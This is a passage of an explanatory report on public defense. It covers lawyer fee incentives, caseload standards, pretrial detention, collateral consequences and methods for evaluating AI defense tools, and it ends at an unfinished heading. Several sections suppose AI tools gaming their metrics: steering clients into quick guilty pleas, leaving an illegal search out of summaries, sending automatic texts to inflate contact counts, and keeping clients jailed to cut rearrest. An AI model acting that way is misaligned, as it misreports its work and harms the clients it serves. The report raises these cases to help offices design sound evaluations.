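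The abstract of a later draft of the study, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, gives the same main figures as the 2021 draft but says the six counties were "arbitrarily chosen." According to the 2021 draft, officials ranked counties by their case results and chose from the middle of the ranking, favoring those with generally good outcomes and enough lawyers to cope if some quit. Because the counties were not chosen at random, the evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would give. Both versions say that changes in who took the cases do not explain the results, although the 2021 draft found that lawyers with steady private work were 9 points more likely to stop taking appointed cases.

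### South Carolina's different result

In November 2012, South Carolina similarly switched from paying appointed lawyers by the hour to paying them $900 per case. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, found that lawyers then reported 48 percent fewer hours per case. They were also about a quarter less likely to go to court, and those who went reported about 30 percent fewer court hours. Court hours are harder to exaggerate because other people are present.

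But Schwall found no clear harm to clients. Using public defenders as the comparison group, he estimated that sentences were about three months shorter under flat fees, though the difference could have been due to chance. He also detected no change in guilty outcomes or reductions to a lesser charge.

One possible explanation is that lawyers had padded their hours before the change, or spent them on work that helped no one. Schwall points out that hourly pay gives a lawyer a reason to resolve cases slowly. A vendor that charges per hour of video processed would have a similar reason to recommend processing all the video, useful or not.

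South Carolina also changed how it hired lawyers. Under the old system, most lawyers in the state had to register for appointments, and courts could not drop the bad ones. Under the new system, the state chose from lawyers who applied, and it could fire them or decline to renew their contracts. Schwall argues that the prospect of future cases may have offset the temptation to do less work.

The court records he used also didn't show whether the state or the client was paying a private lawyer, so he treated every defendant with a private lawyer as affected by the change. If half of those defendants were paying their own lawyers, a real effect would have looked half its actual size. Lee could match each case to the lawyer's payment record, so his study is better evidence on what happened to clients.

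### Would a tool behave like a flat-fee lawyer?

Lee attributes most of the harm in North Carolina to lawyers putting in less effort. He explains this with a simple model of what a lawyer gets from working on a case:

payoff = (1 − θ) × pay + θ × client's result − cost of effort

θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the lawyer cares about the client's result compared with her own pay.

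In an invented example, a lawyer with a θ of 0.5 is deciding how many extra hours to work. The first hour improves the client's result by 12 points, the second by 10, the third by 8 and the fourth by 6. She gives these gains half weight, so they are worth 6, 5, 4 and 3 points to her. Each hour also tires her more than the last, so she subtracts 1 point for the first, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and 4 for the fourth. On a flat fee she stops after three hours, because the 3 points she gains from the fourth are fewer than the 4 she subtracts for fatigue. If hourly pay adds 2 points to the value of each hour, she works the fourth as well. A lawyer with a θ of zero would work no extra hours on a flat fee.

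A tool trained only to close cases would resemble the lawyer with a θ of zero, because it would give no weight to the client's result. Real lawyers have professional duties, and many take appointed cases out of a sense of public service. In Lee's data, male lawyers' reported hours fell by about 14 percent under flat fees, while female lawyers' hours hardly changed. The same fee can therefore affect lawyers differently, but a tool has only the goals its developer trains into it.

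Software also has less reason than a lawyer to skip work. A lawyer who skips the video gets her evening back, while software can process it at little expense and gains nothing by stopping early. The main danger is therefore in what the tool recommends. For the driver with the bag of pills, the fastest way to close the case is to accept probation at the first opportunity. A tool trained to minimize days could recommend this even after processing the video, and could learn to leave the illegal search out of its summary because mentioning it leads to a motion and a delay. This is a prediction, and nobody has trained a defense tool this way to test it.

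The comparison is weaker for a tool that only searches or transcribes, because it can't advise anyone to plead guilty. Its summaries could still lead lawyers to skip the recordings.

### How many hours a case needs

To judge whether a lawyer is too fast, an office needs an estimate of how long the work should take. For decades, the usual reference was a national commission's 1973 recommendation that a lawyer handle no more than 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanors a year. According to the ABA Journal's *In 'watershed moment,' report recommends new guidelines for public defender caseloads*, this works out to 13.9 hours per felony and 5.2 per misdemeanor. These limits counted all felonies equally, whether the charge was murder or a theft just large enough to be a felony.

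The National Public Defense Workload Study replaced these figures in 2023 with separate estimates for 11 types of case. According to SMU's *Using the National Public Defense Workload Study*, researchers reviewed 17 earlier workload studies and recruited 33 experienced defense lawyers. Each lawyer first worked alone, estimating the average time needed for eight tasks, such as investigation and negotiation, in each type of case. They estimated the time needed to provide "reasonably effective assistance of counsel" under professional norms. The lawyers then met, saw the range of estimates, discussed them and revised their own if they wished. They continued until the spread of estimates was small enough compared with the median.

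The table converts hours to cases by assuming a 2,080-hour year, which is 40 hours a week with no vacation.

| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per lawyer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any misdemeanor (1973) | 5.2 | 400 |
| Any felony (1973) | 13.9 | 150 |
| Low-level misdemeanor (2023) | 13.8 | 150 |
| Low-level felony (2023) | 35 | 59 |
| High-level felony other than murder or sex crimes (2023) | 99 | 21 |
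| Murder (2023) | 248 | 8 |
| Felony with a possible life sentence without parole (2023) | 286 | 7 |

These hours are expert opinions, and the panel did not test whether clients do better when a lawyer spends 35 hours on a case instead of 20. The lawyers also received a summary of the 17 earlier studies, so their agreement with those studies is not independent confirmation. Defense lawyers know the work best, but their profession benefits from lower caseload limits.

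Defenders disagree about the study. In a reply to John Gross, a law professor who had criticized it, Clinton, a senior lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, called the study "long overdue" and argued that defenders should use it now to fight excessive caseloads. The American Bar Association's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, had not approved the recommendations when they came out.

An average can also mislead anyone who uses it to judge a single case. SMU gives the example of a lawyer with ten low-level misdemeanors. Nine end in a guilty plea or dismissal after about 4 hours each, and the tenth goes to trial and takes 100. The total is 136 hours, close to the 138 that the standard of 13.8 hours per case predicts, but no single case takes close to 13.8 hours.

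In this example, a tool scored on hours per case would save the most time by persuading the tenth client to plead guilty. A plea after 4 hours instead of a trial would save 96 hours, while halving the work on all nine short cases would save 18.

### Whether lighter caseloads help clients

Studies have rarely examined how public defenders' resources affect case outcomes, according to *Making Gideon Count?*. The paper looked at defendants in 11 large urban counties and found that heavier lawyer caseloads were associated with more pretrial detention, more incarceration and longer sentences for Black defendants. This correlation may not be causal, since counties with overloaded defenders may also have harsher courts. Lee's results point in a similar direction. Under flat fees, incarceration rose by 42 percent for minority defendants and by 33 percent for White defendants.

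Between 2009 and 2014, the state gave Brooklyn defense offices extra money to reduce caseloads to at most 400 misdemeanors or 150 felonies a year. The Center for Court Innovation (2015) evaluated the change, and *New Study on Kings County Shows Benefit of Caseload Caps for Representation Quality* reports that the evaluation found measurable improvements in the quality of representation. Better representation doesn't always lead to better results, and the effect of fewer cases is hard to separate from that of more money. The cap was also no stricter than the 1973 limits.

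*Pay to Play?* (Sukhatme and Jenkins, 2020) provides indirect evidence from 290,633 felony cases in Harris County, which includes Houston. Judges there appointed private lawyers, many of whom donated to the judges' campaigns, and typically gave donors more than twice as many cases as other lawyers. The donors were, if anything, less successful at winning dismissals, acquittals and charge reductions and at keeping clients out of prison. Sukhatme and Jenkins suggest that donors may have had less time for each client. But a lawyer who gets work by donating has less need to earn it by doing well, so caseload may not fully explain their results.

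Strict rules for assigning cases could provide a stronger test, because they can make one lawyer busier than another for reasons unrelated to their skill. *The Impact of Working Conditions on Productivity* (Mahler, 2025) uses such rules in two states to study how workload affects results.

On balance, the evidence suggests that lighter caseloads help clients, but there is too little of it to estimate how much a client gains from each extra hour of a lawyer's time. A vendor therefore cannot convert hours saved into months of prison avoided.

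### Caseload limits in 2026

Washington has gone furthest in reducing public defenders' caseloads. Washington State Bar News' *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court ordered a reduction to 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanor credits per lawyer per year, starting in January 2026 and "as soon as reasonably possible." The old maximum was 150 felonies. If each felony counts as one credit, a county whose lawyers were all at the old limit would need about three times as many lawyers.

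Other states are moving more slowly or in different ways. Michigan's standards limit caseloads and raise pay, according to two guests from the state's defense commission (Public Defenseless Podcast, *Jonah Siegel and Melissa Wangler on Michigan's Reforms*). Illinois has begun hiring a statewide public defender to address differences in staffing, pay and workload between counties (Meisel, 2026, *Public defense reform advances as Illinois moves to hire statewide public defender*). California published its own workload study (OSPD, 2025, *California Public Defense Workloads*), and its governor signed two laws on public defense in September 2026 (Rubin, 2026, *These two new California laws seek to fix problems with public defense*).

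Limiting caseloads does not create more lawyers. In San Francisco, a judge fined the head of the public defender's office $26,000 after the office declined some new cases because its lawyers had no capacity (Charles, 2026, *When a Public Defender Has to Say No*). In Oregon, more than 4,000 defendants had no lawyer in April 2025. The number waiting has since fallen by 66 percent in a year (Merison, 2026, *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*). That is good news for defendants who got a lawyer, but the figure doesn't show how much time each lawyer has for them.

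Counties that cannot hire enough lawyers to meet a new caseload limit have a reason to buy AI, because they can argue that software lets each lawyer safely handle more cases. The 2023 estimates are much higher than the old ones partly because of the growth of digital evidence such as body-camera video, which many AI tools help review. The argument could be right for the hours spent reviewing that evidence, but it is much weaker for the hours a lawyer spends talking with clients.

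### What to do with five saved hours

Suppose a tool cuts five hours from a 35-hour felony case by transcribing video and drafting routine motions. A lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year could spend the saved time on the same clients or take on more clients.

| | Same clients | More clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per year | 59 | 69 |
| Lawyer's hours per client | 35 | 30 |
| Saved hours spent on each client | 5 | 0 |
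| Increase in cases closed | None | 17% |

The first option doesn't raise the count of closed cases. But if five more hours of investigation would win a dismissal for one client in 20, the lawyer would get about three more dismissals a year.

The second option gives ten more people a lawyer, and its value depends on what would otherwise have happened to them. In a place like Oregon in 2025, some might have waited months for a lawyer, so taking their cases could do more good than the three dismissals. In a county where everyone already has a lawyer, the main effect could be that the county saves a salary because six lawyers can do the work of seven.

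The five hours may also be an overestimate. If the lawyer spends two of them checking the tool's transcripts and drafts, each case takes 32 hours. An office that had already assigned her 69 clients would need 2,208 hours of work from her in a 2,080-hour year. She would have to work 128 hours of overtime or do less for her clients. An office should measure the total time per case, including checking and correcting, before it changes anyone's caseload.

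Time saved may be the wrong measure for the most overloaded lawyers. A lawyer with 150 felonies a year has less than 14 hours for each and may never have watched most of the video. A tool that reviews the recordings can't save her time she wasn't spending on them, but it can show her what they contain, which may lead her to file a motion she would otherwise have missed. Her cases would then take longer, so scoring the tool on speed would penalize its most useful work.

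### When delay hurts the client

Still, speed matters to clients, especially those in jail while their cases are pending, who clearly gain from a dismissal that comes 27 days earlier. Delay can also destroy evidence that would help the defense. A store may record over its security video after a few weeks, and a witness who remembers in March that the driver refused the search may be unsure by September. But delay can weaken the prosecution's case too, so a good lawyer may have reasons to wait.

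Rewarding a tool for getting defense work done early is safer than rewarding it for closing cases early. North Carolina recommends that appointed lawyers contact a client within two days of getting the case, and an office could measure how often a tool helps them do so. It could also record how many days pass before someone asks a store for its video and before the lawyer reviews the police recordings. A vendor could game the measure of client contact by sending every client an automatic text message, so the office should count only real conversations.

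An office that also tracks how many days cases take to close should report the figures separately for dismissals and guilty pleas, and for clients in and out of jail. In the driver's case, a tool could flag the search on the second day, and his lawyer could file a motion to exclude the pills in the first week. The judge might then take two months to rule. A score based on early work would give the tool full credit, but a score based on closing dates would rank it below a tool that persuaded him to plead guilty before anyone filed the motion.

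## Detention before trial and consequences after the case

Suppose the driver cannot pay bail and spends two months in jail before the judge rules on the search. The judge excludes the pills, and the prosecutor drops the case. A tool scored on convictions, dismissals or sentence length would get a perfect score, even though its client spent those two months in jail and may have lost his job and apartment.

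In the 75 largest US counties, one in five felony defendants held before trial later had their charges dismissed or won an acquittal, according to figures cited in *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021). Most detained defendants are in jail because they have not paid bail. In 2009, 34 percent of felony defendants in those counties were held for this reason, while judges refused bail outright to only 4 percent. A typical bail amount was $10,000.

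An evaluator can fix part of this by counting every day in custody from the arrest onward. For example, two clients might each spend 60 days in jail before one is cleared and the other pleads guilty and receives a sentence of time served. A score based on sentences counts zero days for the first and 60 for the second, although jail records show 60 for both.

### How detention produces guilty pleas

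Detention also changes how the case ends. A client in jail on a minor charge can often go home the day he pleads guilty, an incentive that a client already at home doesn't have. Comparing the two groups directly would exaggerate detention's effect, because judges tend to detain people with longer records and more serious charges.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang got around this by using differences between bail judges. Their 2018 study covered over 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Which bail judge a defendant saw was close to random, and some judges were stricter than others. In an invented example, a strict judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one detains 40. If 1.4 more of the strict judge's hundred are later convicted, those extra convictions belong to the 10 people whose detention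 depended on the judge:

1.4 ÷ 10 = 14 percentage points

Researchers found that release before trial lowered the chance of being found guilty by 14 percentage points, mainly because the chance of pleading guilty fell by 10.8 points. Their estimate relies on the assumption that the bail judge affects the verdict only through detention. This is plausible where a different judge handles the trial and sentence, as happens in many places.

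The estimate applies only to defendants about whom judges disagree, who made up about 13 percent of the sample. Dobbie and Yang note that these defendants were much more likely than others to face misdemeanor or nonviolent charges. They are probably the clients a well-prepared lawyer has the best chance of getting released, so the estimate is more useful to a defense office than the 13 percent suggests.

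*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) found a similar effect in Harris County, Texas, where more than half of misdemeanor defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. The detailed figures here come from the 2016 draft, which uses 380,689 cases. Detained defendants were 23.6 percentage points more likely to be convicted than released ones. The gap shrank to 14 points among defendants with the same bail amount and similar charges, records and neighborhoods.

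| Result | Released defendants | Estimated effect of detention |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 55.7% | +14.0 points |
| Pleaded guilty | 52.8% | +13.3 points |
| Sentenced to jail | 40.2% | +17.2 points |
| Average jail sentence, everyone | 7.4 days | +8.7 days |
| Sentenced to probation | 22.9% | −7.6 points |

The effect on convictions was 19.5 percentage points for people with no earlier charges in the county and 9.2 for the rest. Heaton and colleagues suggest that people in jail for the first time may be especially eager to make a deal and get out.

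As a check, the researchers compared defendants by the day of their bail hearing. Tuesday and Thursday defendants had the same average bail, $2,297, but 44.2 percent of the Thursday group got out, compared with 40.6 percent of the Tuesday group. Relatives can more easily come to pay on a weekend, when many have just been paid. Using this difference, the researchers estimated that detention raised the chance of conviction by 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 35. The range is wide because the hearing day affected detention for so few people. For the same reason, even a small unrecorded difference between Tuesday and Thursday defendants could distort the result.

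They rejected a calculation that also adjusted for whether the defendant had a court-appointed lawyer, which reduced the estimated effect of detention on convictions from 14 points to 4.2. Detention partly determines who gets such a lawyer, since judges granted 90 percent of detained defendants' requests and 44 percent of released defendants'. Adjusting for the lawyer therefore removed some of the effect they were trying to measure. An evaluator would make a similar mistake by comparing two AI defense tools only among clients with the same detention status. If one tool helps more clients get released, and release leads to fewer convictions, that comparison would leave out both benefits.

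### Meeting a lawyer before the first hearing

In Santa Clara County, California, people who can't afford a lawyer usually first meet their public defender at arraignment, two to five days after arrest. The lawyer has a few minutes with each client and may represent 20 people in one session. In early 2020, the public defender's office tried sending lawyers to the jail sooner. It had too few staff to see everyone, so it offered the service only to people booked on certain days, which changed from week to week.

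Lacoe, Fischer and Raphael (2024), in *The Effect of a Pre-Arraignment Legal Representation Pilot on Pretrial Release*, compared people booked on days when the pilot offered a meeting with a lawyer before arraignment with similar people booked on other days. The early meeting raised the chance of release before trial by 28 percentage points and of dismissal by 36 points. California Policy Lab's brief on the study, *Providing Early Legal Counsel Reduces Jail Time and Improves Case Outcomes*, adds that the chance of conviction fell by 27 points, from 36 percent among comparable people without the service. Clients who got the early meeting spent an average of 6 days in jail, counting time both before and after their cases ended, compared with 29 for the others.

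These very large effects come from very few people. The study's 2023 working paper covers 600 eligible cases, of which 101 were booked on a service day and only 40 received the service. A 27-point fall in convictions among 40 people means about 11 fewer people convicted. The researchers also had to correct for the clients whom the lawyers did not reach. People booked on service days were up to 8.9 points more likely to be released, but only about a third of those who could have benefited saw a lawyer early, so the effect per person served is about three times as large. As in the Philadelphia murder study, this correction also magnifies chance variation. The pilot could not collect more cases because it ended when the courts closed for the pandemic in March 2020.

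The early lawyers asked about the arrest, the client's job, family and housing, and sometimes whether a car needed moving or a child needed picking up from school. They used the answers to argue for release, and started investigating while evidence was still fresh. The study can't separate the effects of these two kinds of work. A client's case might have been dismissed because he was free to help with his defense, or because his lawyer reached a witness on the second day.

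Software could help with some of this, for example by turning a short interview into a release argument that lists the employer's name and the sister's address. This is an inference, since the pilot tested a visit from a lawyer rather than software. The benefit also depends on when the office starts using the tool. If it starts when the prosecutor hands over the video, the bail hearing is already over, and an evaluator may not notice the missed opportunity because the tool's records begin after the detention decision.

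### Holistic defense in the Bronx

A defense office can also take on work beyond the criminal case. At the Bronx Defenders, which practices holistic defense, social workers and civil lawyers help clients with problems such as a threatened eviction. The Legal Aid Society, a traditional defender, represents people in the same Bronx courts, and cases went largely to whichever office was covering the court shift when the defendant came in.

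*The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton, 2019) used this arrangement to compare the two offices across more than half a million cases. Holistic defense did not change the conviction rate, but it made a jail or prison sentence 16 percent less likely and shortened the expected sentence by 24 percent. The study detected no effect on later offending. The Bronx Defenders' press release about the study also lists less detention before trial among the benefits.

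A tool scored on convictions would therefore have treated the two offices as equal, although one kept its clients out of custody for about 1.1 million days over ten years. Philadelphia's public defenders showed a similar pattern in murder cases. Two of the Bronx researchers also ran the Philadelphia study, but the two studies differed in city, charges and method of assignment.

The comparison cannot show which part of the holistic model helped. Social workers may have found treatment places that persuaded judges to choose probation, or the office may have attracted better lawyers. The comparison also covers only criminal case results and later offending. If a civil lawyer saved a client's apartment, the figures don't include that, though it may have mattered most to the client.

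The Bronx study covers one office in one borough, so its results may not hold elsewhere. *Examining the Effectiveness of Indigent Defense Team Services* (2019), by Ostrom and Bowman for the National Center for State Courts, evaluates how three very different public defender offices put holistic practices to work, in Bowling Green, Kentucky; Minneapolis; and Providence County, Rhode Island. It examines how offices build holistic defense teams, which the Bronx study largely leaves out. The Bronx study is the stronger evidence on whether holistic defense reduces custody, because the court shifts divided similar clients between two offices, but an office in Kentucky would still need to know whether it could hire the social workers.

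### Collateral consequences and *Padilla*

The eviction is a collateral consequence, an effect of a case that isn't part of the sentence. Even a misdemeanor conviction can lead to deportation, loss of child custody or public benefits, and trouble finding work or housing. The judge usually doesn't impose these, and the court's record of the sentence doesn't list them.

Many courts long held that a lawyer had no constitutional duty to warn clients about such consequences. The Supreme Court changed this for deportation in *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010). Jose Padilla, a Vietnam War veteran, had been a lawful permanent resident for more than 40 years when police arrested him for transporting marijuana. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, his lawyer wrongly assured him that a plea would not put his immigration status at risk because he had lived in the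 United States for so long. He pleaded guilty to an offense that made deportation almost certain.

The Court held that the Sixth Amendment requires defense lawyers to tell noncitizen clients whether a plea carries a risk of deportation. When the law makes that consequence "truly clear," the lawyer must state it correctly. Otherwise, the lawyer need only warn that the charges may have immigration consequences. The Court did not decide how far lawyers must go in warning about other consequences, such as losing a professional license or public housing.

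An evaluator can test whether a tool meets this duty without waiting for a deportation. Immigration lawyers could write the correct advice for a few hundred old plea offers, and the evaluator could compare the tool's warnings with theirs. The score should penalize both missed risks and false alarms, because a tool penalized only for missed risks could learn to attach "this plea may affect your immigration status" to every offer. That warning would have been useless to Padilla, who needed to know that he would almost certainly be deported.

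A correct warning also depends on the client's citizenship, which may be missing from the file. If nobody has asked, a tool may treat the client as a citizen. An office could require an answer before the tool gives any plea advice, but it would then hold a list of its noncitizen clients that it would have to keep confidential.

### What a first felony conviction costs

Employers can look up a conviction years after the case. To measure how much this matters, researchers need to compare people who committed similar offenses but ended up with different records. In *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021) made this comparison among first-time felony defendants in Harris County, where diversion mostly meant deferred adjudication, which is probation without a formal conviction.

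The county's use of diversion changed abruptly twice. It fell in 1994, when Texas revised its criminal penalties, and rose in 2007, after voters rejected a plan for more jail space. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel compared people whose cases fell just before each change with people whose cases fell just after. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. Something else could have changed at the same time, but to explain both results it would have had to change twice, in opposite directions.

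Diversion cut reoffending in half and raised quarterly employment by nearly 50 percent over ten years. The difference persisted after 20 years. Someone who would otherwise have worked in 16 of the next 40 quarters would work in about 24, or two more years of employment.

These figures strengthen the case for counting convictions, at least for a client facing his first felony. In the earlier choice between a felony plea with 60 days in jail and a misdemeanor plea with 120, the extra 60 days could be worth serving if a misdemeanor record does much less damage than a felony record. The study compared felony convictions with diversion, so applying it to this choice is an inference, and the result may not apply to someone who already has three felonies. Diversion would still be risky for the father with the green card, because immigration law can treat it as a conviction.

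Lighter treatment doesn't always reduce reoffending. *Second chance*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel's summary of their work, cites a 2015 study in which harsher punishment for drunk driving seemed to deter people from driving drunk again. A developer predicting rearrest would have to treat a first theft charge and a drunk-driving charge differently.

In the Philadelphia and Miami data, detention before trial also lowered the chance of having a formal job three to four years after the bail hearing by 9.4 percentage points, or 25 percent. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang attribute this to the stigma of the convictions that detention produces. If they are right, part of the benefit of winning a bail hearing comes years later, when the client applies for a job.

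### Records held by other agencies

By then, the office has probably replaced the tool several times. The later results are also scattered among agencies that have no reason to send them to a defense office.

| Result | When it is known | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Days in jail before the outcome | When the case ends | County jail |
| Missed court dates | When the case ends | Court |
| Rearrest | Months or years later | Police and courts, perhaps in another state |
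| Deportation | Often months or years later | Federal immigration agencies |
| Later employment | Years later | Tax and unemployment insurance agencies |
| Loss of housing | Weeks to years later | A landlord or shelter, or nobody |

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang had to match court files to federal tax records to study employment. A software vendor is unlikely to get access to those tax records, and many clients would not want it to. The tax data would also miss many people paid in cash, and only 32 percent of the people detained in the two cities had held a formal job in the year before arrest. The criminal histories that Heaton and colleagues used covered only Harris County, so someone with a record in Dallas could look like a first-time defendant.

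### Predicting late results from early ones

Researchers in other fields also have to wait years for the outcomes they want to measure. One solution is the surrogate index, which *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) defines as the predicted value of a late outcome given several early ones. Medicine has long used single surrogates, such as tumor size in place of cancer deaths. The 2025 version of the paper extends this practice by combining several early outcomes, which can be of quite different kinds.

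Suppose an office wants to know how a tool affects the number of quarters its clients work over the next ten years. It first needs old records that contain both early and late results. In this invented example, a formula fitted to clients from a decade ago is:

predicted quarters worked = 20 − 6 if convicted of a felony − 1 for every 30 days in jail + 8 if employed after six months

The office then randomly assigns new cases to be handled with or without the tool, waits six months and applies the formula to both groups.

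| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of a felony | 30% | 40% |
| Average days in jail | 15 | 30 |
| Employed after six months | 50% | 45% |
| Predicted quarters worked | 21.7 | 20.2 |

The estimated effect is 1.5 more quarters of work per client, and the office has it nine and a half years early.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment that followed people for nine years. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over all nine years. This estimate was also more precise than one based on the long-term results themselves, with standard errors 35 percent smaller, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

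The method depends on the strong assumption that using the tool affects the late result only through the early results in the index. If so, two clients with the same early results should have the same prospects on average, whether or not their lawyers used the tool.

A defense tool could cause this formula to overestimate clients' prospects. Suppose the tool lowers the conviction rate entirely by steering clients into deferred adjudication, and half of them later fail probation and are convicted. None of them has a conviction at six months, so the formula predicts the same outcomes for them as for people who avoid conviction for good. In the example, the 10-point drop in felony convictions added 0.6 quarters to the prediction, but only half of that gain would be real. An index that omits immigration status could make a worse error by predicting ten years of American employment for someone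 who will be deported in two years.

The old formula must also still apply. It may not if employers now check criminal records more often, or if a new state law seals them sooner, because a conviction then has different consequences from those it had ten years ago. Job training also has the advantage that early employment closely resembles later employment, while a bail decision is less directly related to whether someone will be working in 2036.

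Athey and colleagues suggest checking the assumptions against other results as they come in. The office could use the six-month data to predict employment after two years, then see whether the prediction was equally accurate for clients with and without the tool. If clients with the tool did worse than predicted, something important was missing from the index.

Training a tool on the index would be riskier than using the index to evaluate one. The formula adds 8 quarters for a client who is employed after six months because past clients with jobs tended to keep working. A tool trained to raise that number could push clients into any temporary job that lasts until the six-month check. The index would rise by the full 8 quarters for each of them, even if the job ended the following week.

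### Release rate and rearrest as targets

Release rate is available much sooner, and raising it mostly helps the client. But it can reward bad advice if the evaluator counts all releases. A client who pleads guilty for time served goes home that day, so a tool trained to get people out quickly could recommend the same pleas that make detention so harmful. Lacoe and colleagues counted only release before trial, leaving out people who got out after finishing a jail sentence. A tool's evaluator should likewise exclude release obtained by pleading guilty.

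Days in jail is a better measure than a simple release rate, which doesn't distinguish someone freed on the first day from someone freed on the fortieth. Neither measure includes the fees or restrictions that come with release. A family that uses a bail bondsman usually pays a fee of about 10 percent of the bail, or $1,000 on $10,000 bail, and doesn't get it back even if the case is dismissed. Other clients go home with an ankle monitor or a curfew that makes it hard to work.

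Release rates also depend on how much money clients have. In Harris County, people from the poorest neighborhoods were about 8 percentage points more likely to stay in jail than others with the same bail amounts, while those from the richest were 9 points less likely. A vendor could report a better release rate by selling to an office with better-off clients.

Releasing more people also has downsides, though they may be small. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. The program cut the total hours they spent in jail by 43 percent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which could have been chance. A missed court date inconveniences the court and can put the client back in jail. Dobbie and Yang cite research showing that text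 message reminders greatly reduce missed appearances, so a tool that sends them would help both the court and the client.

Rearrest is harder to defend as a target. Preventing it mainly serves the public, although clients also benefit from staying out of trouble. In Philadelphia and Miami, detention lowered the chance of rearrest by 18.9 percentage points before the case ended, because people in jail have little opportunity to be arrested, but raised it by 12.1 points afterward. A tool scored on rearrests within three months would do well by leaving clients in jail. Even over five years, it could get a better score from a long prison sentence than from a dismissal.

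Rearrest also depends on where the police patrol, and an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime. A tool built to minimize rearrest might put less effort into freeing a client whose neighborhood made rearrest likely. His own lawyer's software would then work like the risk assessments that courts already use to decide whom to detain.

Counties pay for much of the defense and have good reason to care about rearrest. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang estimated that detaining a typical borderline defendant costs society between $55,143 and $99,124 more than it saves, counting jail costs, crime, missed court dates and lost work. A defender could cite that estimate when asking a county for money, but it would be a poor measure for the defender's own tool to optimize because it leaves out the value of the client's freedom.

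## Testing a tool in use and combining the measures

An office can check a tool's output in an afternoon, but it may wait years to learn how the tool affected its clients. It can check, for example, whether the tool found the right brief or whether a memo mentions the illegal search, and it can repeat these checks with every new version. To find out whether clients end up better off, the office also needs a trial on real cases and a way to combine conflicting results.

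### How New Jersey tested its search tool

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the search tool for past briefs that New Jersey's public defender's office and Princeton researchers built together. A defender types a question, and the tool returns five paragraphs from a collection of 2,896 appellate briefs, plus internal documents and public directives.

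The office had first tried software that writes answers. Experienced defenders tested NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, with 100 questions. They found problems in 66 percent of its answers, such as invented citations or missed legal distinctions. Newer models might do much better, but the office chose search, which returns text that its own lawyers wrote.

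Over three rounds, defenders then submitted 194 queries to the search tool. They rated most of the paragraphs it returned, marking 66 percent of those they rated as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. Because many of the documents are confidential, the researchers also built a public test from 170 of the queries and 856 public documents. Software narrowed the candidates for each query, and the researchers read up to seven of them, marking 543 paragraphs as relevant.

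People don't fully agree on which paragraphs are relevant to a query. An independent annotator with law school experience judged 100 pairs of queries and paragraphs from the public test. Cohen's kappa between the annotator and the researchers was only 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, mostly because the annotator accepted slightly relevant paragraphs. A small gap between two search models might therefore disappear with a different annotator.

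The researchers compared eight models by Recall@5, the share of relevant paragraphs that appear in the top five results. If four paragraphs are relevant and two of them appear in the top five, recall is 50 percent. Four of the models show the pattern.

| Model | Recall on the defenders' labels | Recall on the public test |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (small) | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| E5-large-v2 (small) | 29.6% | 27.4% |
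| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (large) | 40.2% | 37.1% |
| NV-Embed-v2 (large) | 51.9% | 31.3% |

Larger models did better, but NV-Embed-v2's lead in the first column is misleading. The first version of the tool used that model to choose its five paragraphs, so the defenders labelled only what the model had found, and any better paragraph it missed was never marked as relevant. NV-Embed-v2 came fourth on the public test. A vendor would get the same advantage if an office asked its lawyers to grade only the results that the vendor's product returned.

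Training on standard legal datasets made the models worse at this job. One dataset, BarExam-QA, uses questions from the exam that lawyers take to qualify. Another, LePaRD, links passages that judges quote to the text leading up to the quotation. Training on BarExam-QA raised recall on its own questions by 1.7 points, but training on either dataset lowered recall on the defenders' queries. The researchers think these datasets are too different from what defenders type. Defenders' queries average about nine words, and one was just "803(c)(27)", the number of an evidence rule.

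Another query was "reverse 404b", where the defense uses another person's past acts to show that the client is innocent. The models returned only paragraphs about the ordinary 404(b) rule, which prosecutors typically use to bring up the defendant's own past acts.

Training helped when the material resembled defenders' work. The researchers taught a language model to write queries like the real ones, filtered out the poor examples and added a short legal analysis to each query. Training on these queries raised E5-large-v2's recall on the public test from 27.4 to 36.3 percent, almost as high as a much larger model's. A high score on a general legal benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a tool suits a defense office. The New Jersey test also comes from a single office, so an office in Texas should check a tool on its own lawyers' queries.

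### What search relevance leaves out

One New Jersey defender asked whether consent to a search is valid if the traffic stop was illegal. Suppose the tool finds a paragraph in a brief that directly addresses this question. The paragraph counts as relevant even if the side that filed the brief lost on appeal, because the labels don't record who won. But it helps a driver in that situation only if the driver's lawyer uses it in a motion that persuades the judge or the prosecutor.

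The office has publicly described the tool's benefit as time saved. Stammbach and Henderson quote New Jersey's public defender, Jennifer Sellitti, as saying that gathering the core arguments for a brief used to take hours and now takes seconds. Saving time is useful, but neither the time saved nor the recall score shows whether any client got a better result.

Recall is still a sensible target for the search component, since finding the right brief is useful whatever the client's goal.

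### A model that leaned toward prosecution

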